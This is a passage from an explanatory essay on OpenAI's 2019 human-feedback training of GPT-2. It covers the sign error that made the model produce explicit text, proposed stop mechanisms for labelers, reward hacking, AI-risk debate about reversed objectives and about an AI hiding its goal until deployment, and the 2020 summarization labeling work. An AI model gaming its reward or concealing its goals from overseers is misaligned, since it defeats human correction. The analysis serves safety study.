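The instructions also covered "otherwise offensive" content, which labelers should have rejected just as firmly. The formula suggests why the researchers mention only sexual content. Among texts with equally low scores, the policy keeps the starting model's proportions, so the most common kind of forbidden text appears most often. This explanation is a guess, since it assumes that the reward model scored all forbidden text about the same.

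### Where the signs could have flipped

OpenAI released part of its code, and Hugging Face's reproduction describes how that code computes the reward. For each token of a continuation, the program subtracts the token's log-probability under the starting model from its log-probability under the policy, then multiplies the difference by β to get that token's share of the penalty. It adds the reward model's score at the last token.

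Hugging Face's explanation of this step contains a sign error. In its example, the score is 0.4, and the policy has become more likely to write the last token, with a difference of 0.635. The explanation gives the reward for that token as β × 0.635 + 0.4, which would reward the policy for moving away from the starting model. At β = 0.15, this formula gives about 0.50, whereas correctly subtracting the β term gives about 0.30.

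The code itself has the right sign. In *lm-human-preference-details*, the developer vwxyzjn published logs from runs of OpenAI's program. One continuation has a score of 1.86, a divergence of 7.88 and a total reward of 0.68, which is 1.86 − 0.15 × 7.88. The sign in the written explanation would have given 3.04. The equation for the reward model's loss in Ziegler and colleagues' paper is also missing a minus sign, so both of the main published descriptions of this system contain a sign error like the one that caused the incident.

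The steps suggest how one bug could have caused two flips. What follows is a reconstruction, because OpenAI never published the faulty code. Suppose that the refactor introduced a shared setting s, equal to 1 if the program should maximize a quantity and −1 if it should minimize it, and that the program used s both when it computed the penalty and when it computed the total:

R = s · ( r − s · β · K ) = s · r − s² · β · K

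With s = 1, this is the correct reward. With s = −1, the score changes sign, but the penalty stays the same because s² is still 1. One wrong value in one place would match the researchers' description, in which the same bug flipped both.

An incomplete change of convention could also have caused the error. Some programs maximize a reward and others minimize a loss, and converting from one to the other means reversing the sign of every term. If a programmer reversed the score but forgot the penalty, the result would be −r − β·K. This explanation is simpler, but it fits the researchers' account less well because the penalty's sign would never have changed.

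### What OpenAI did not publish

OpenAI published neither the faulty line nor any of the text the model wrote. The released code handles only offline data collection, so if the bug was in the online system, the code around it is not public either.

A few printed continuations might have helped to locate the bug. The researchers gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens. If the bug flipped the sign after that step, the −1 became +1, and the model was rewarded for leaving out the period. If it flipped the sign before, the penalty still worked. However, a large enough reward for explicit content might have hidden the effect.

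The length of the run is also unknown, except that it finished while the researchers slept. One of vwxyzjn's logs, from a sentiment run with the smallest version of GPT-2, shows an elapsed time of 16,212. If the unit is seconds, that run took about four and a half hours, which would fit into a night. OpenAI used a larger model and probably different hardware, so the comparison is rough.

Both of OpenAI's accounts suggest that labelers were judging the model's output during the run. They say that a way for "any labeler" to stop the training could have prevented the problem, which would have been impossible if no labeler was seeing the output. But neither account says directly that labelers were doing this, and the main published sentiment model was trained offline.

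The researchers also write that the instructions told labelers to give explicit text "very low ratings". The published experiments used no ratings, but an earlier version of the project did, so the bug may date from that stage. Or the phrase may loosely describe the published instructions, which tell labelers to treat such text as strongly negative.

### The story as others retell it

Many people know the incident from a 2024 video by the animation channel Rational Animations. The forum user Writer, who reworked the script and posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits it mainly to Jai. The video calls the reward model the "Values Coach" and the starting model the "Coherence Coach", and combines them into a "Megacoach". In the video, the inverted code affected both the Coherence Coach and the Megacoach. This matches the reading above, in which the penalty was flipped twice and the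 score once, and it correctly explains why the text stayed fluent.

The script adds several details that are not in OpenAI's accounts. It opens with one researcher making a typo, and later has that researcher changing the code one night before going home. OpenAI mentions only a refactor and doesn't say who made it or when. The script also suggests that somebody deleted a single minus sign, but it calls this "plausible" and says that OpenAI never revealed the details. The introduction to the post, however, states as fact that the incident involved "flipping a single minus sign".

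The script's most important addition is a feedback loop. According to the script, as the model's text became more explicit, the labelers judged it more harshly, the reward model learned more about what they disliked, and the reversed reward pushed the model further. This could have happened if the run was online, but the bug could produce explicit text without it. In the numerical example above, the explicit continuation rises from 0.1% to 80% even though the reward model never changes.

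Live labels might have made things much worse, depending on how the labelers answered. If they were giving ratings, they could have given every explicit continuation the lowest mark. If they were picking the best of four, they would soon have had to choose among four explicit continuations. Those choices would have taught the reward model which explicit text was least bad, but little about how it compared with other text. The online system's mixed requests would have kept supplying that comparison, because they included GPT-2's own continuations.

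### A cord for the labelers to pull

The researchers proposed letting any labeler stop a training run, much as a worker in a Toyota factory who notices a defect can pull the Andon cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the assembly line. Labelers were awake while the researchers slept, and they needed no technical knowledge to see that something was wrong when they were asked to choose the happiest of four continuations and all four were erotica.

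Labelers can stop a faulty training run only if they see the output while the model is still training. In an offline run they never do. Even in an online run with 5,000 labels, they would see at most 20,000 of the two million continuations, or 1%. That is enough to notice a model that writes only explicit text, but they could miss a rarer fault.

The researchers' plan to switch to batched data collection makes the proposal harder to carry out, because labelers would see results only after each round of training. They would discover a reversed sign before the next round, but a cord could not stop the round in progress unless the researchers also sent samples to people during training.

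Labelers would also need a way to report the problem. The system sent Scale AI a prompt and four continuations, and received only the number of the chosen one. There was no option for "none of these" or "something is broken". A single freelancer might also not realize the model was faulty. The instructions mentioned explicit content, so labelers had reason to expect some, and Scale AI mixed in benchmark questions made from the untrained model's output, which would have looked normal throughout. A sensible version of the cord might require reports from several labelers, or pause the run after the first report until a researcher could check it.

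The online system already had part of the necessary machinery, since training paused automatically if the labels fell behind schedule. If all the labelers had refused to answer, the run would have stopped, but one person's refusal would not have stopped it because the request could go to someone else.

An automatic check might have worked even better for this bug. The mixed requests measured how often labelers preferred the current policy to GPT-2. This figure should be about 50% at the start of a run, when the two models are identical, and it rises in a healthy run. With the reward reversed, it would have dropped towards zero. A program could have stopped training when the figure fell below, say, 30%, without a labeler having to judge that something was wrong or a researcher having to be awake. The average score from the reward model would also have fallen, if the program recorded it before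 the flip, but the KL divergence would probably have looked normal.

Neither safeguard would have caught the copying summarizers. A cord that lets labelers stop a run only helps when they dislike the model's output, and they liked the copied summaries. The policy's win rate against GPT-2 was also over 90%.

### Was it reward hacking?

The explicit text counts as reward hacking under the broad definition, because it earned the highest reward the program offered and nobody at OpenAI wanted it. The formal definition by Skalse and colleagues supports the same conclusion. If the reward model's score represents the true reward, a reversed score is as hackable as a proxy can be, because every gain in the reversed score is an equal loss in the true reward.

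In the sign-error run, the reward model was apparently right. It gave explicit text a very low score, as the labelers would have, but the program then reversed the sign of that score, and the optimizer correctly maximized the faulty objective. In the usual examples, training instead finds a loophole, where a score that is right about most behavior is wrong about some. The policy that wrote "easily easily easily" found one, because the classifier wrongly rated that text as almost certainly positive.

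Writer's script classifies the incident as "outer misalignment", which it defines as failing to optimize for what you want because you failed to specify it correctly. Whether that fits depends on what counts as the specification. The labelers' instructions and the formula in the paper both expressed what the researchers wanted, but the running program did not, so the label is fair if the program is the specification.

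"Implementation error" seems the more useful description because the usual remedies for reward hacking would not have fixed the problem. Stopping early can help with over-optimization, which often starts with real improvement, but a policy trained on a reversed score gets worse from the first update. Raising β would have kept the policy closer to GPT-2, and so less explicit, but no setting would have made it more cheerful than GPT-2. More careful labels would have done harm, because a reward model that recognized the worst text more reliably would, with its sign reversed, have pushed the policy toward that text more effectively.

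## How outside readers interpreted the sign error

Some writers on AI risk had worried about reversed objectives before OpenAI's bug, though in much more powerful systems. In *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) argues that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with abilities as broad as a person's, should be far from any design that would lead to a "hyperexistential" outcome. He uses this term for outcomes worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips, the field's usual example of a worthless goal.

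If engineers had an exact description of what people value, a function V that gives every possible future a number, and tried to build an AGI to maximize it, a single sign error could make the AGI maximize −V instead. It would then seek the future that people would find worst. Most other wrong goals would lead an AGI to kill everyone, but would give it no reason to keep people alive and suffering. Anyone trying to extort the AGI could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective.

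Yudkowsky uses the term "shalt-not backfire" for the general problem that telling a system what to avoid brings its design closer to that of a system that seeks it. OpenAI's bug is a small example, since without the labelers' rule against explicit text, the model would probably have written gloomy fiction instead.

### Decoys and missing information

One apparent fix is to add a decoy term, W, so that the AGI maximizes V + W. W is a huge penalty for something harmless that nobody would otherwise make, such as sheets of paper with a particular string of characters on them. If the sign of the whole sum flipped, the AGI would fill the universe with those sheets.

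Anirandis, a user of the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, pointed out that this works only if the sign of the whole sum flips. Suppose the AGI can spend each unit of resources on human flourishing (V = +1), suffering (V = −1) or decoy paper (W = −10).

| The AGI maximizes | Flourishing | Suffering | Decoy paper | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V + W | +1 | −1 | −10 | Flourishing |
| −(V + W) | −1 | +1 | +10 | Decoy paper |
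| −V + W | −1 | +1 | −10 | Suffering |

OpenAI's bug was of the last kind. Its net effect was to reverse the reward model's score and leave the KL penalty unchanged, so a decoy added as a separate term would not have helped.

Yudkowsky rejects the simple decoy for a different reason. A capable AGI would realize that only W would ever cause the paper to appear, so it would remove W when it designed its successor. He suggests that W could instead penalize something that would occasionally happen anyway, with a weight low enough that the AGI would spend only a little effort preventing it.

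Anirandis also cites a proposal by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong. In it, the AI maximizes X·U, where U measures how good the world is on a scale from 0 to 1 and X is a trivial feature that the AI can set to 1 or −1. The AI will set X to 1 and make U as high as possible. If the sign flips and the AI minimizes X·U, it will set X to −1 and still make U as high as possible. But an error inside U, such as one that replaces it with 1 − U, would defeat this scheme.

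Yudkowsky's preferred remedy is to give an early AGI no description of anything worse than death, so that a reversed sign could not make it pursue such an outcome. If the AGI learned from labeled examples, the labelers would give death and everything worse the same label. It would also perform limited tasks and avoid all effects on the world except those its operators had approved.

He considers the objection that engineers could simply prevent the error, since nobody worries that a calculator that answers 34 to 17 + 17 is close in design to one that answers −34. He thinks prevention may be the best available approach to avoiding ordinary extinction, because any AGI powerful enough to save the world is close in design to one that would destroy it. But he thinks designers can try to stay far away from fates worse than death, because these are a much smaller set of outcomes.

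Two readers objected on Arbital, the reference site that published the essay. One argued that an AGI with a single label for everything bad could not choose the lesser evil, or help a severely ill person who was begging to die. The other doubted that a system could learn what people value without learning what they disvalue, because value is mostly relative. To learn whether someone values a cheeseburger, the system would have to compare having one with not having one.

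The second objection applies directly to OpenAI's method. The reward model learns only from comparisons, so anything that helps it recognize better text also helps it recognize worse text. Picking the best of four reveals less about the bottom of the scale than a full ranking would, because the labeler doesn't rank the three rejected texts, but an explicit text that loses to nearly everything will still get a very low score.

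### Early reactions

OpenAI's post reached the technology forum Hacker News in September 2019. Much of the discussion was about how to get the 774-million-parameter model, what it cost to run, and whether Scale AI might sell its labeling service to hobbyists. But one reader saw the bug as an example of how easily an AI can turn evil when its makers aren't worrying about safety, and noted that the only people with the authority to stop it were asleep.

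The point about authority is fair, but OpenAI had undertaken the project partly as safety research, so the people who made the mistake were already concerned about safety. The 2024 video script posted by Writer still described the model as evil, with a typo that "birthed an evil AI", but the model had no malice and wrote what the program rewarded.

Another reader raised the bug in a comment on *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. They observe that much AGI safety research tries to learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, and discuss the dangers of giving an AI any model of people. The commenter quoted OpenAI's account and said it made them take more seriously the possibility of a bug negating an AGI's objective. The bug is relevant to Kumar and Garrabrant's subject because an AI can systematically pursue the opposite of what people want only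 if it has some representation of what they want.

The longest argument followed in 2020, when Anirandis asked on LessWrong how likely such a bug was to cause a hyperexistential catastrophe. Anirandis had believed that the worst outcomes would require a near miracle, but OpenAI's bug seemed to be the kind of error that could cause them.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Rohin Shah, the Alignment Newsletter writer who had praised the project's human evaluation, replied that people would turn such a system off, as OpenAI had done. He did not expect an AI to learn fast enough to stop them.

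By OpenAI's own account, the researchers noticed the problem only after training had finished, too late to turn anything off. The fault was obvious once they looked, which supports Shah's view that a reversed goal is easy to recognize. But nobody with the power to stop the run was watching it, and the delay was harmless only because the model could do nothing but write text. A system that could act in the world might have caused damage overnight.

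Shah also expected that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would usually learn nothing, as had happened many times when he made the same mistake himself. A game-playing agent that starts with no skills and gets rewarded for losing never has to learn to play. GPT-2, however, was already fluent before it was trained on the reversed reward, so it only had to change what it wrote about.

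He thought a sign error could be dangerous if an AI already knew a great deal about the world and then received a programmed goal that it interpreted literally. He seriously doubted that developers would build AGI that way, and said that if they did, specifying the right goal would be the larger problem. OpenAI's system fell between his two cases. It acquired its abilities before its goal, as in the dangerous case, but it learned the goal gradually through training. Developers still train large language models in this order, so it is less reassuring than it sounded in 2020 that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed goal learns few skills.

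Anirandis raised the same issue by asking whether a reversed AGI could behave well during training and turn on people after deployment. Anirandis was told that deception takes skills a system would need time to learn, and came to agree that a reversed goal could plausibly survive training only if the system was already smart enough to think about hiding it. GPT-2 did not try to hide anything, so the case can't show what a more capable model would do.

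### How much else has to work?

Another respondent to the 2020 question put the probability near zero, because almost everything except the sign would have to be right. The AGI would need a correct description of human values and a very effective way of optimizing it. Otherwise, it would use people as fuel or building material. The respondent added that GPT-2 was far from perfect and that its output was nowhere near as bad as possible.

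OpenAI had called the output "maximally bad", and both descriptions are defensible. The text was at the bottom of the labelers' scale, but the scale covered only short passages of fiction. To reach the bottom, the system needed only fluent writing, a reward model that recognized explicit text, and a working KL penalty, so it didn't have to be nearly perfect. Producing a fate worse than death would require a far more complete model of human values. The objection is therefore strong against the catastrophe Anirandis feared, but weaker against lesser harms, for which a crude model of what people dislike may be enough.

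In a related exchange, a participant argued that many sign errors would not produce the opposite of what was intended. Reversing a forum's sort order would put the worst-rated comments at the top, but an error that made each upvote lower a comment's score would put comments with no votes first. Similarly, if an AI got a bonus for trying new strategies, reversing only that bonus could leave it unable to learn anything. Anirandis replied that GPT-2 had kept learning effectively despite its reversed reward.

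Two of the three possible sign errors in OpenAI's reward would have produced only gibberish, which supports the participant's point. The incident shows that the third can happen, but one case isn't enough to tell how common it is.

### Errors after deployment

Anirandis later concluded that developers would probably catch such an obvious bug before deploying an AGI, and began to worry more about errors introduced afterwards. Anirandis was most troubled by an example from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, in which a programmer changes the meaning of a true-or-false setting in a database but doesn't update every program that uses it, and an AI that is still learning starts making its target measure as bad as possible.

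Shah's point about systems that never learn anything would not apply if the AI were already competent when the sign changed. This scenario is also close to what OpenAI described, since the 2019 bug came from a refactor of existing code. But OpenAI's error occurred during an experiment, and nobody has reported that it reached a deployed product.

Anirandis expected the developers of something as important as an AGI to monitor it around the clock, and took the sleeping researchers as a sign that OpenAI could have been more careful. A reply in the same discussion pointed out that many organizations have careful developers, automated tests and checking tools, but that each of these sometimes fails, and disasters happen when they all fail at once.

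One participant thought the bug would have been easy to prevent, since an extra hour spent reading the code could have caught it. That might have worked, but people often overlook sign errors when they read, including those in the published descriptions of OpenAI's system. An automatic check on the policy's win rate would be more dependable than another reading.

Shah expected the bug to happen again but not to have a large effect on the world. He warned that a campaign about it could make machine-learning researchers think that concerns about AI risk were crazy. He believed this harm would outweigh the campaign's benefit even if the risk were 1 in 30,000.

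### The probabilities

When asked for a starting estimate, one participant suggested a chance of about 1 in 3,000, give or take a factor of ten. Shah's argument had reduced it tenfold, to around 1 in 30,000. The participant admitted having no specific figure in mind beforehand, so these numbers reflect a level of worry more than a calculation.

Shah's estimate was narrower and assumed that the sign error had already happened. If developers trained a blank-slate AI on the negative of the intended objective, he thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that it would kill everyone before they noticed. He went no lower because he generally distrusted very small probabilities and doubted that he could make a million such statements and be wrong about only one.

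Another participant also settled on about one in a million, reasoning that the error had already occurred at least once, in an important system at a major AI company, and that greater care in future would reduce the chance only about tenfold. This participant thought even one in a million was too high for an outcome so bad.

Shah replied that people should not act on a probability they chose only because they were uncomfortable with smaller ones. He compared this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger claims to be God and threatens to torture an enormous number of people unless you hand over five dollars. Shah would give the stranger's claim a probability of about one in a million and still refuse to pay.

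A sign error would lead to catastrophe only if it occurred in an important system, the system pursued the reversed goal competently, and people failed to stop it before it did irreversible harm. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first step has a 10% chance and the second has a 10% chance given the first. An overall probability of one in a million would then mean that people fail to stop only 1 in 10,000 such systems. OpenAI's bug makes the first two steps more believable. It also shows that people can miss a problem overnight, but not that a powerful AI could keep them from fixing it in the morning.

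### A toxicity score reversed on purpose, 2022

A chemistry study published in 2022 is a closer parallel than the AGI scenarios. A company that made machine-learning software for drug discovery tested how its system could be misused. The software normally searched for molecules with a desired biological effect and low predicted toxicity. The researchers reversed the toxicity target so that it searched for poisonous molecules. Within six hours, it had generated one of the most potent known chemical warfare agents and many other molecules that it predicted would be even deadlier.

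In both cases, people had built a model to recognize something they wanted to avoid, and a reversed sign turned it into a way to find it. The rest of the objective didn't change, so OpenAI's KL penalty still kept the text fluent and the drug software still targeted biological activity. Neither system needed a complete account of human values to produce something people strongly wanted to avoid.

The chemists reversed the score deliberately, though, and needed some knowledge of their field to direct the search. Their experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often such reversals happen by accident, and better evidence of how easily someone could misuse a model built for safety. The possible harm was also much greater than in OpenAI's case, because someone might try to make the listed molecules and poison people with them, whereas OpenAI's model had only produced unwanted text.

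Yudkowsky's advice to use one label for everything sufficiently bad would offer some protection here. If the software gave every molecule above a certain toxicity the same score, reversing that score would still favor poisons, but it would not favor the deadliest over the rest. This would make ordinary drug research harder, because chemists could no longer use the score to tell a slightly too toxic candidate, which they might be able to improve, from a hopeless one.

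## 2020: new labeling methods and the decline of copying

OpenAI's second summarization project was largely an attempt to improve label quality. Ziegler and colleagues had blamed poor labels for their summarizers' copying, and a year later Stiennon and colleagues, six of whom had worked on the first project, rebuilt the labeling process. The new models copied less, and labelers and researchers now mostly agreed about which summaries were good. But so much else changed at the same time that the published results can't show how much of the improvement came from the labels.

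### Why the first labelers hurried

Scale AI's *How to Label 1M Data Points/Week* (2019) describes the first project from the labeling company's side. OpenAI needed about 5,000 labels an hour, in addition to the half-hour deadline. Scale AI normally sent a task through several people and held each finished batch until it knew more about who had done the work. The deadline prevented both, so one person answered each query and Scale AI sent the answer straight back to OpenAI.

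Scale AI caught one shortcut, on the task of picking the most descriptive of four continuations. An audit found a dip in quality, and the average time per task had started to fall. The most descriptive option was very often the longest, so a freelancer who always picked the longest could pass the company's checks and earn far more than one who read carefully. Scale AI corrected this by adding benchmark questions on which the longest option was wrong.

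OpenAI reports nothing similar for summaries, so this doesn't prove that the summary labelers chose copied sentences to save time. But it makes the company's suspicion more plausible, because the same system had rewarded a similar habit on another task.

### The new process

In 2020, OpenAI paid labelers by the hour to compare summaries. Hourly pay removed the main reason to rush, although labelers still had to meet a minimum speed. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors, according to its blog post on the project. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale AI and Lionbridge, and worked on a website that OpenAI had built.

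The researchers first compared many summaries themselves, discussed disagreements with a few early labelers, and then wrote instructions for everyone else. New labelers went through paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some comparisons, they immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the labelers who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

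Before comparing two summaries, a labeler read them without seeing the post and wrote down what each seemed to say. Stiennon and colleagues found that these "naive interpretations" exposed ambiguities that a labeler might miss after reading the post. The step also made the copying shortcut harder to use, though the researchers don't mention this. Without the post, a labeler couldn't tell which sentences came from it, and by the time the post appeared, the labeler had already read both summaries for their meaning. The labeler then rated the pair on a nine-point scale, from confident that one summary was better to confident that the other was.

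The labeling instructions also changed. In 2019, the only faults they listed involved material that wasn't in the source. The 2020 instructions listed six criteria, and the researchers gave more weight to those near the top. The first was whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. A copied opening sentence is usually accurate, but it often doesn't capture the essence of the post.

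The researchers checked the labelers' work throughout the project. Each labeler got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare labelers. The researchers also answered some questions themselves to see how often each labeler agreed with them. OpenAI dismissed the labelers who did worst. Labelers could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room, attend office hours, or talk through disagreements on a video call.

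### Labels in batches

These checks take time that online collection had not allowed. Ziegler and colleagues had already proposed solving this by collecting a large batch of labels, training the reward model, training the policy while the reward model stays fixed, and then collecting another batch from the new policy. Rohin Shah, commenting on the LessWrong thread *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), thought the benefit was mainly practical, since researchers can examine a large batch as a unit.

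Stiennon and colleagues call this "offline" collection, but later batches in 2020 included summaries from newly trained policies, whereas every label in the offline runs of 2019 compared outputs of the untrained model. The researchers trained successive reward models on about 11,000, 42,000, 47,000 and 65,000 comparisons, with each set containing all the earlier ones. They had no fixed plan for which models to sample from and chose "what seemed best at the time". Only about 23% of the comparisons in the final set included a summary from a policy trained with PPO.

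Labelers' standards may shift during a project that runs for months. Most batches therefore included some comparisons between the supervised baseline and the reference summaries. A change in labelers' preference between the two would probably have meant that their standards had shifted, but that preference stayed roughly constant.

Under the new process, labelers spent thousands of hours producing the final dataset of 64,832 comparisons. At the rate Scale AI describes for 2019, its workforce could have delivered the same number of labels in about 13 hours.

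### How often people agreed

Labelers chose the same summary as a researcher 77% of the time (±2 points), and two researchers chose the same one 73% of the time (±4 points). The difference may be due to chance. In 2019, a labeler and a researcher had agreed on Reddit summaries only 38% of the time.

The figures from the two years are not directly comparable. People in 2020 chose between two summaries instead of four, which raises chance agreement from 25% to 50%. Stiennon and colleagues also left out comparisons where either person was indifferent, which probably removed many of the hardest ones. The summaries came from different models, too.

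The agreement rate for two options can still be roughly converted to a rate for four by assuming that two people agree for a real reason on some questions and guess on all the others. If they agree on 73% of questions with two options, they have a real reason on 46% and match by luck on half of the remaining 54%. With four options, they would match by luck on only a quarter of that 54%, for a total of about 60%. Researchers agreed with each other 61% of the time in 2019, so the task seems to have been about equally ambiguous in both years.

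The same conversion reduces the labelers' 77% to about 65%, compared with the 38% measured in 2019. This model of guessing is crude, and excluding indifferent answers inflates the 2020 figures, but neither problem seems large enough to explain the whole difference.

The pattern of agreement among labelers also changed, which can be seen without converting any figures. In 2019, labelers agreed about Reddit summaries more often with one another than with the researchers. In 2020, the reverse was true. On one set of summaries, labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time and with one another 69% of the time.

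The 77% agreement rate comes from comparisons between two summaries by the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised baseline. Across the whole training set, labelers and researchers agreed an estimated 73% of the time. Agreement was lowest on the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same feedback-trained policy, and fell to about 65% for the least proficient labelers.

Stiennon and colleagues also tried removing doubtful labels, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were still worth including, and leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers didn't help. Perhaps the new process worked more by giving everyone a similar idea of a good summary than by removing bad labels.

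### Better summaries, by a smaller margin

Labelers preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries to the Reddit references 70% of the time. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61% of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times that size 43% of the time. These rates are far below the 96% from 2019, but they are more credible because researchers and labelers agreed on 73% of the underlying comparisons.

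Labelers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. The feedback models beat the supervised baselines on all four, most clearly on coverage. The larger feedback model still made factual mistakes, but it received a perfect overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the reference summaries and 20% for the supervised baseline of the same size.

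The pseudonymous commenter nostalgebraist objected that the labelers who judged the final models in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* seemed to be the same ones who had supplied the training labels. The 2019 evaluation had the same weakness.

The researchers' agreement with the labelers partly answers the objection. If the feedback model had won by exploiting a habit peculiar to the labelers, researchers who compared the same summaries should often have disagreed with them. But the labelers had learned their standard from the researchers, so the comparison still favored a model trained on that standard over Reddit users who did not know it.

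Nostalgebraist also wanted to know whether ordinary supervised training on better data would have closed the gap. OpenAI did not test this. A fair test would have required labelers to spend a similar amount of time writing good summaries for a model to imitate, and the researchers considered that too expensive.

### How much the new models copied

Stiennon and colleagues measured copying using *bigrams*, or pairs of neighboring words, whereas their predecessors had counted whole sentences. For each summary, they found the longest series of bigrams that also appeared in the source in the same order, with gaps allowed. The overlap is the length of that series divided by the number of bigrams in the summary.

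Ordinary paraphrases score quite high on this measure. If a post says "my boss gave me a new schedule on Monday" and the summary is "my boss changed my schedule on Monday", three of the summary's six bigrams match ("my boss", "schedule on" and "on Monday"), so the overlap is 50% even though the summary copies no sentence.

| Bigram overlap with the source | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
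|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 66.7% | 61.4% | 76.3% | 76.2% |
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Human feedback on Reddit summaries | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

The column headings give the model size in billions of parameters. The human-written news references had an overlap of 36.8%, lower than any model's.

These percentages aren't directly comparable to the 71% and 98% of sentences copied in 2019, but they do rule out copying on that scale. Sentences copied whole and kept in their original order overlap completely with the source. With an average overlap of 46%, copied sentences could have made up at most about half of the larger model's Reddit summaries. The true share was probably much lower, since the paraphrased parts would also have overlapped somewhat.

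However, feedback training reduced copying only in the larger model, whose overlap fell by 3 to 6 points compared with its supervised baseline. The smaller model's overlap rose by 4 to 5 points over its own baseline. The pattern is the same for Reddit posts and news articles, so it is less likely to be an accident of one dataset. Still, the table covers only one feedback model of each size and gives no margins of error.

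The researchers also tested how well copying predicted people's choices between pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model. Always picking the summary with more overlap with the source text would have matched the labelers' choices 58% of the time and the researchers' choices 62% of the time. So both groups still slightly favored copied text, the researchers at least as much as the labelers. This supports the more innocent explanation from 2019, that copied text is often better because it is more likely to be accurate.

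For pairs from the larger feedback model, the same rule matched labelers' choices only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. By then, the amount of copying was a poor predictor of which summary a labeler would prefer.

### Too many changes at once

The new labeling process is an appealing explanation for the decline in copying, but it was one of several differences between the projects.

| | 2019 | 2020 |
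|---|---|---|
| Model size | 774 million parameters | 1.3 and 6.7 billion |
| Starting point | GPT-2 | A model trained on reference summaries |
| Texts used in feedback training | Reddit posts or news articles | Reddit posts from selected forums |
| Longest summary | 75 tokens | 48 tokens |
| Each label | Best of four | Better of two |
| Timing | Mostly during policy training | In batches between runs |

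The supervised starting point alone could have produced most of the decline. Ziegler and colleagues had already used one for their combined model, which seldom copied whole sentences from Reddit posts even though its labels came from the hurried process. The KL penalty helps explain this, since it kept the combined model close to the supervised model, which also seldom copied whole sentences.

But the combined model's paraphrases were often wrong, and labelers usually preferred the copying model. The 2020 model was the first to paraphrase and still please careful labelers, who also rated it more accurate than its supervised baseline. Better labels may have contributed more to this success than to the decline in copying. Larger models probably also helped, since they tend to paraphrase more accurately.

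The choice of texts mattered too. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about 3 million Reddit posts down to 123,169, keeping only those with reference summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They removed duplicates, follow-up posts and forums that outsiders would struggle to understand. Roughly two thirds of the remaining posts were about relationships.

OpenAI also avoided training on news articles, mainly because simple copying already does so well on them. When the 2020 feedback models summarized news, they were applying what they had learned from Reddit, and no reward model had rewarded them for copying an article. Their lower overlap with the articles therefore doesn't show how the new labels would have affected copying if OpenAI had trained on news again.

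The two feedback models differed in size but learned from the same labels. Copying rose in one and fell in the other, so good labels alone did not guarantee less copying. This comparison comes closest to isolating a cause. The researchers could have measured the effect of the labels by training two otherwise identical models, one on hurried labels and one on careful ones, but they report no such experiment.

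### Lead-3 again

The 2020 labelers had good training, hourly pay and regular feedback, but they still preferred copied news summaries. They rated lead-3, which copies an article's first three sentences, above the reference summaries and every model.

| News summaries | Average length in characters | Average rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-3 | 475 | 6.23 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 |
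| Reference summaries | 314 | 5.54 |
| 6.7B model supervised on news | 300 | 5.40 |
| 6.7B feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model supervised on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |

Much of lead-3's advantage came from its length. It was about 50% longer than the references, and longer summaries cover more. Stiennon and colleagues used a regression to estimate that lead-3 would have scored 5.68 at the references' average length, which would reduce its lead from 0.69 points to 0.14.

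Even a tie would have been surprising, so the researchers checked the labelers' work. In 20 of 143 cases, a labeler had rated lead-3 at least three points higher than the reference. Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article and 10 added information that wasn't in it. The references won by a similar margin in only 7 cases. The researchers also read the labelers' explanations and thought they made sense.

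The reference summaries are highlights that news sites often write for people who have already read the headline, which the dataset leaves out. One article reports that a Dutch technology company hired pole-dancing robots to attract people to an event in London. The reference mentions only that the robots are made of old car parts, have security cameras for heads, and first appeared in an artist's show. It received a 3, while lead-3, which explains who hired the robots and why, received a 7.

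This overturns part of the 2019 account. OpenAI had defended the references and treated the labelers' preference for lead-3 as a sign of a shortcut. That preference now looks mostly reasonable for news articles, and some of the mismatch may have come from researchers trusting the references too much.

On Reddit posts, labelers in 2019 had nearly always preferred lead-3 to the references, but in 2020 Stiennon and colleagues found that simple copying rules did poorly. In one post, a woman complains that her boyfriend is neglecting her and his studies for a video game. The first two sentences only greet Reddit and describe the relationship as great. Used as a summary, these sentences scored 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall.

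Careful labelers evidently did not reward a copied sentence just for being accurate. The 2019 labelers may therefore have been taking a shortcut on Reddit posts, even if their choices on news were sound. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had removed many of the worst Reddit references by 2020 and the copied summaries were shorter.

### Length as a new confound

Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write summaries close to the 48-token limit. Some of the feedback models' success could therefore have come from length alone.

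To estimate how much, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the labelers' choices. It can be written as

log( P(A) / P(B) ) = s_A − s_B + c · log( length_A / length_B )

Here P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that a labeler prefers the summary from model A or model B. The numbers s_A and s_B measure how much labelers like each model apart from length, and c measures the effect of length. If the lengths are equal, the last term is zero, and the equation predicts how often each model would win without a length advantage.

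After correcting for summary length, the larger feedback model's win rate against the references fell from 70% to 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between the feedback model and the supervised model at 6.7 billion parameters. The larger feedback model still beat its supervised baseline at every summary length the researchers examined.

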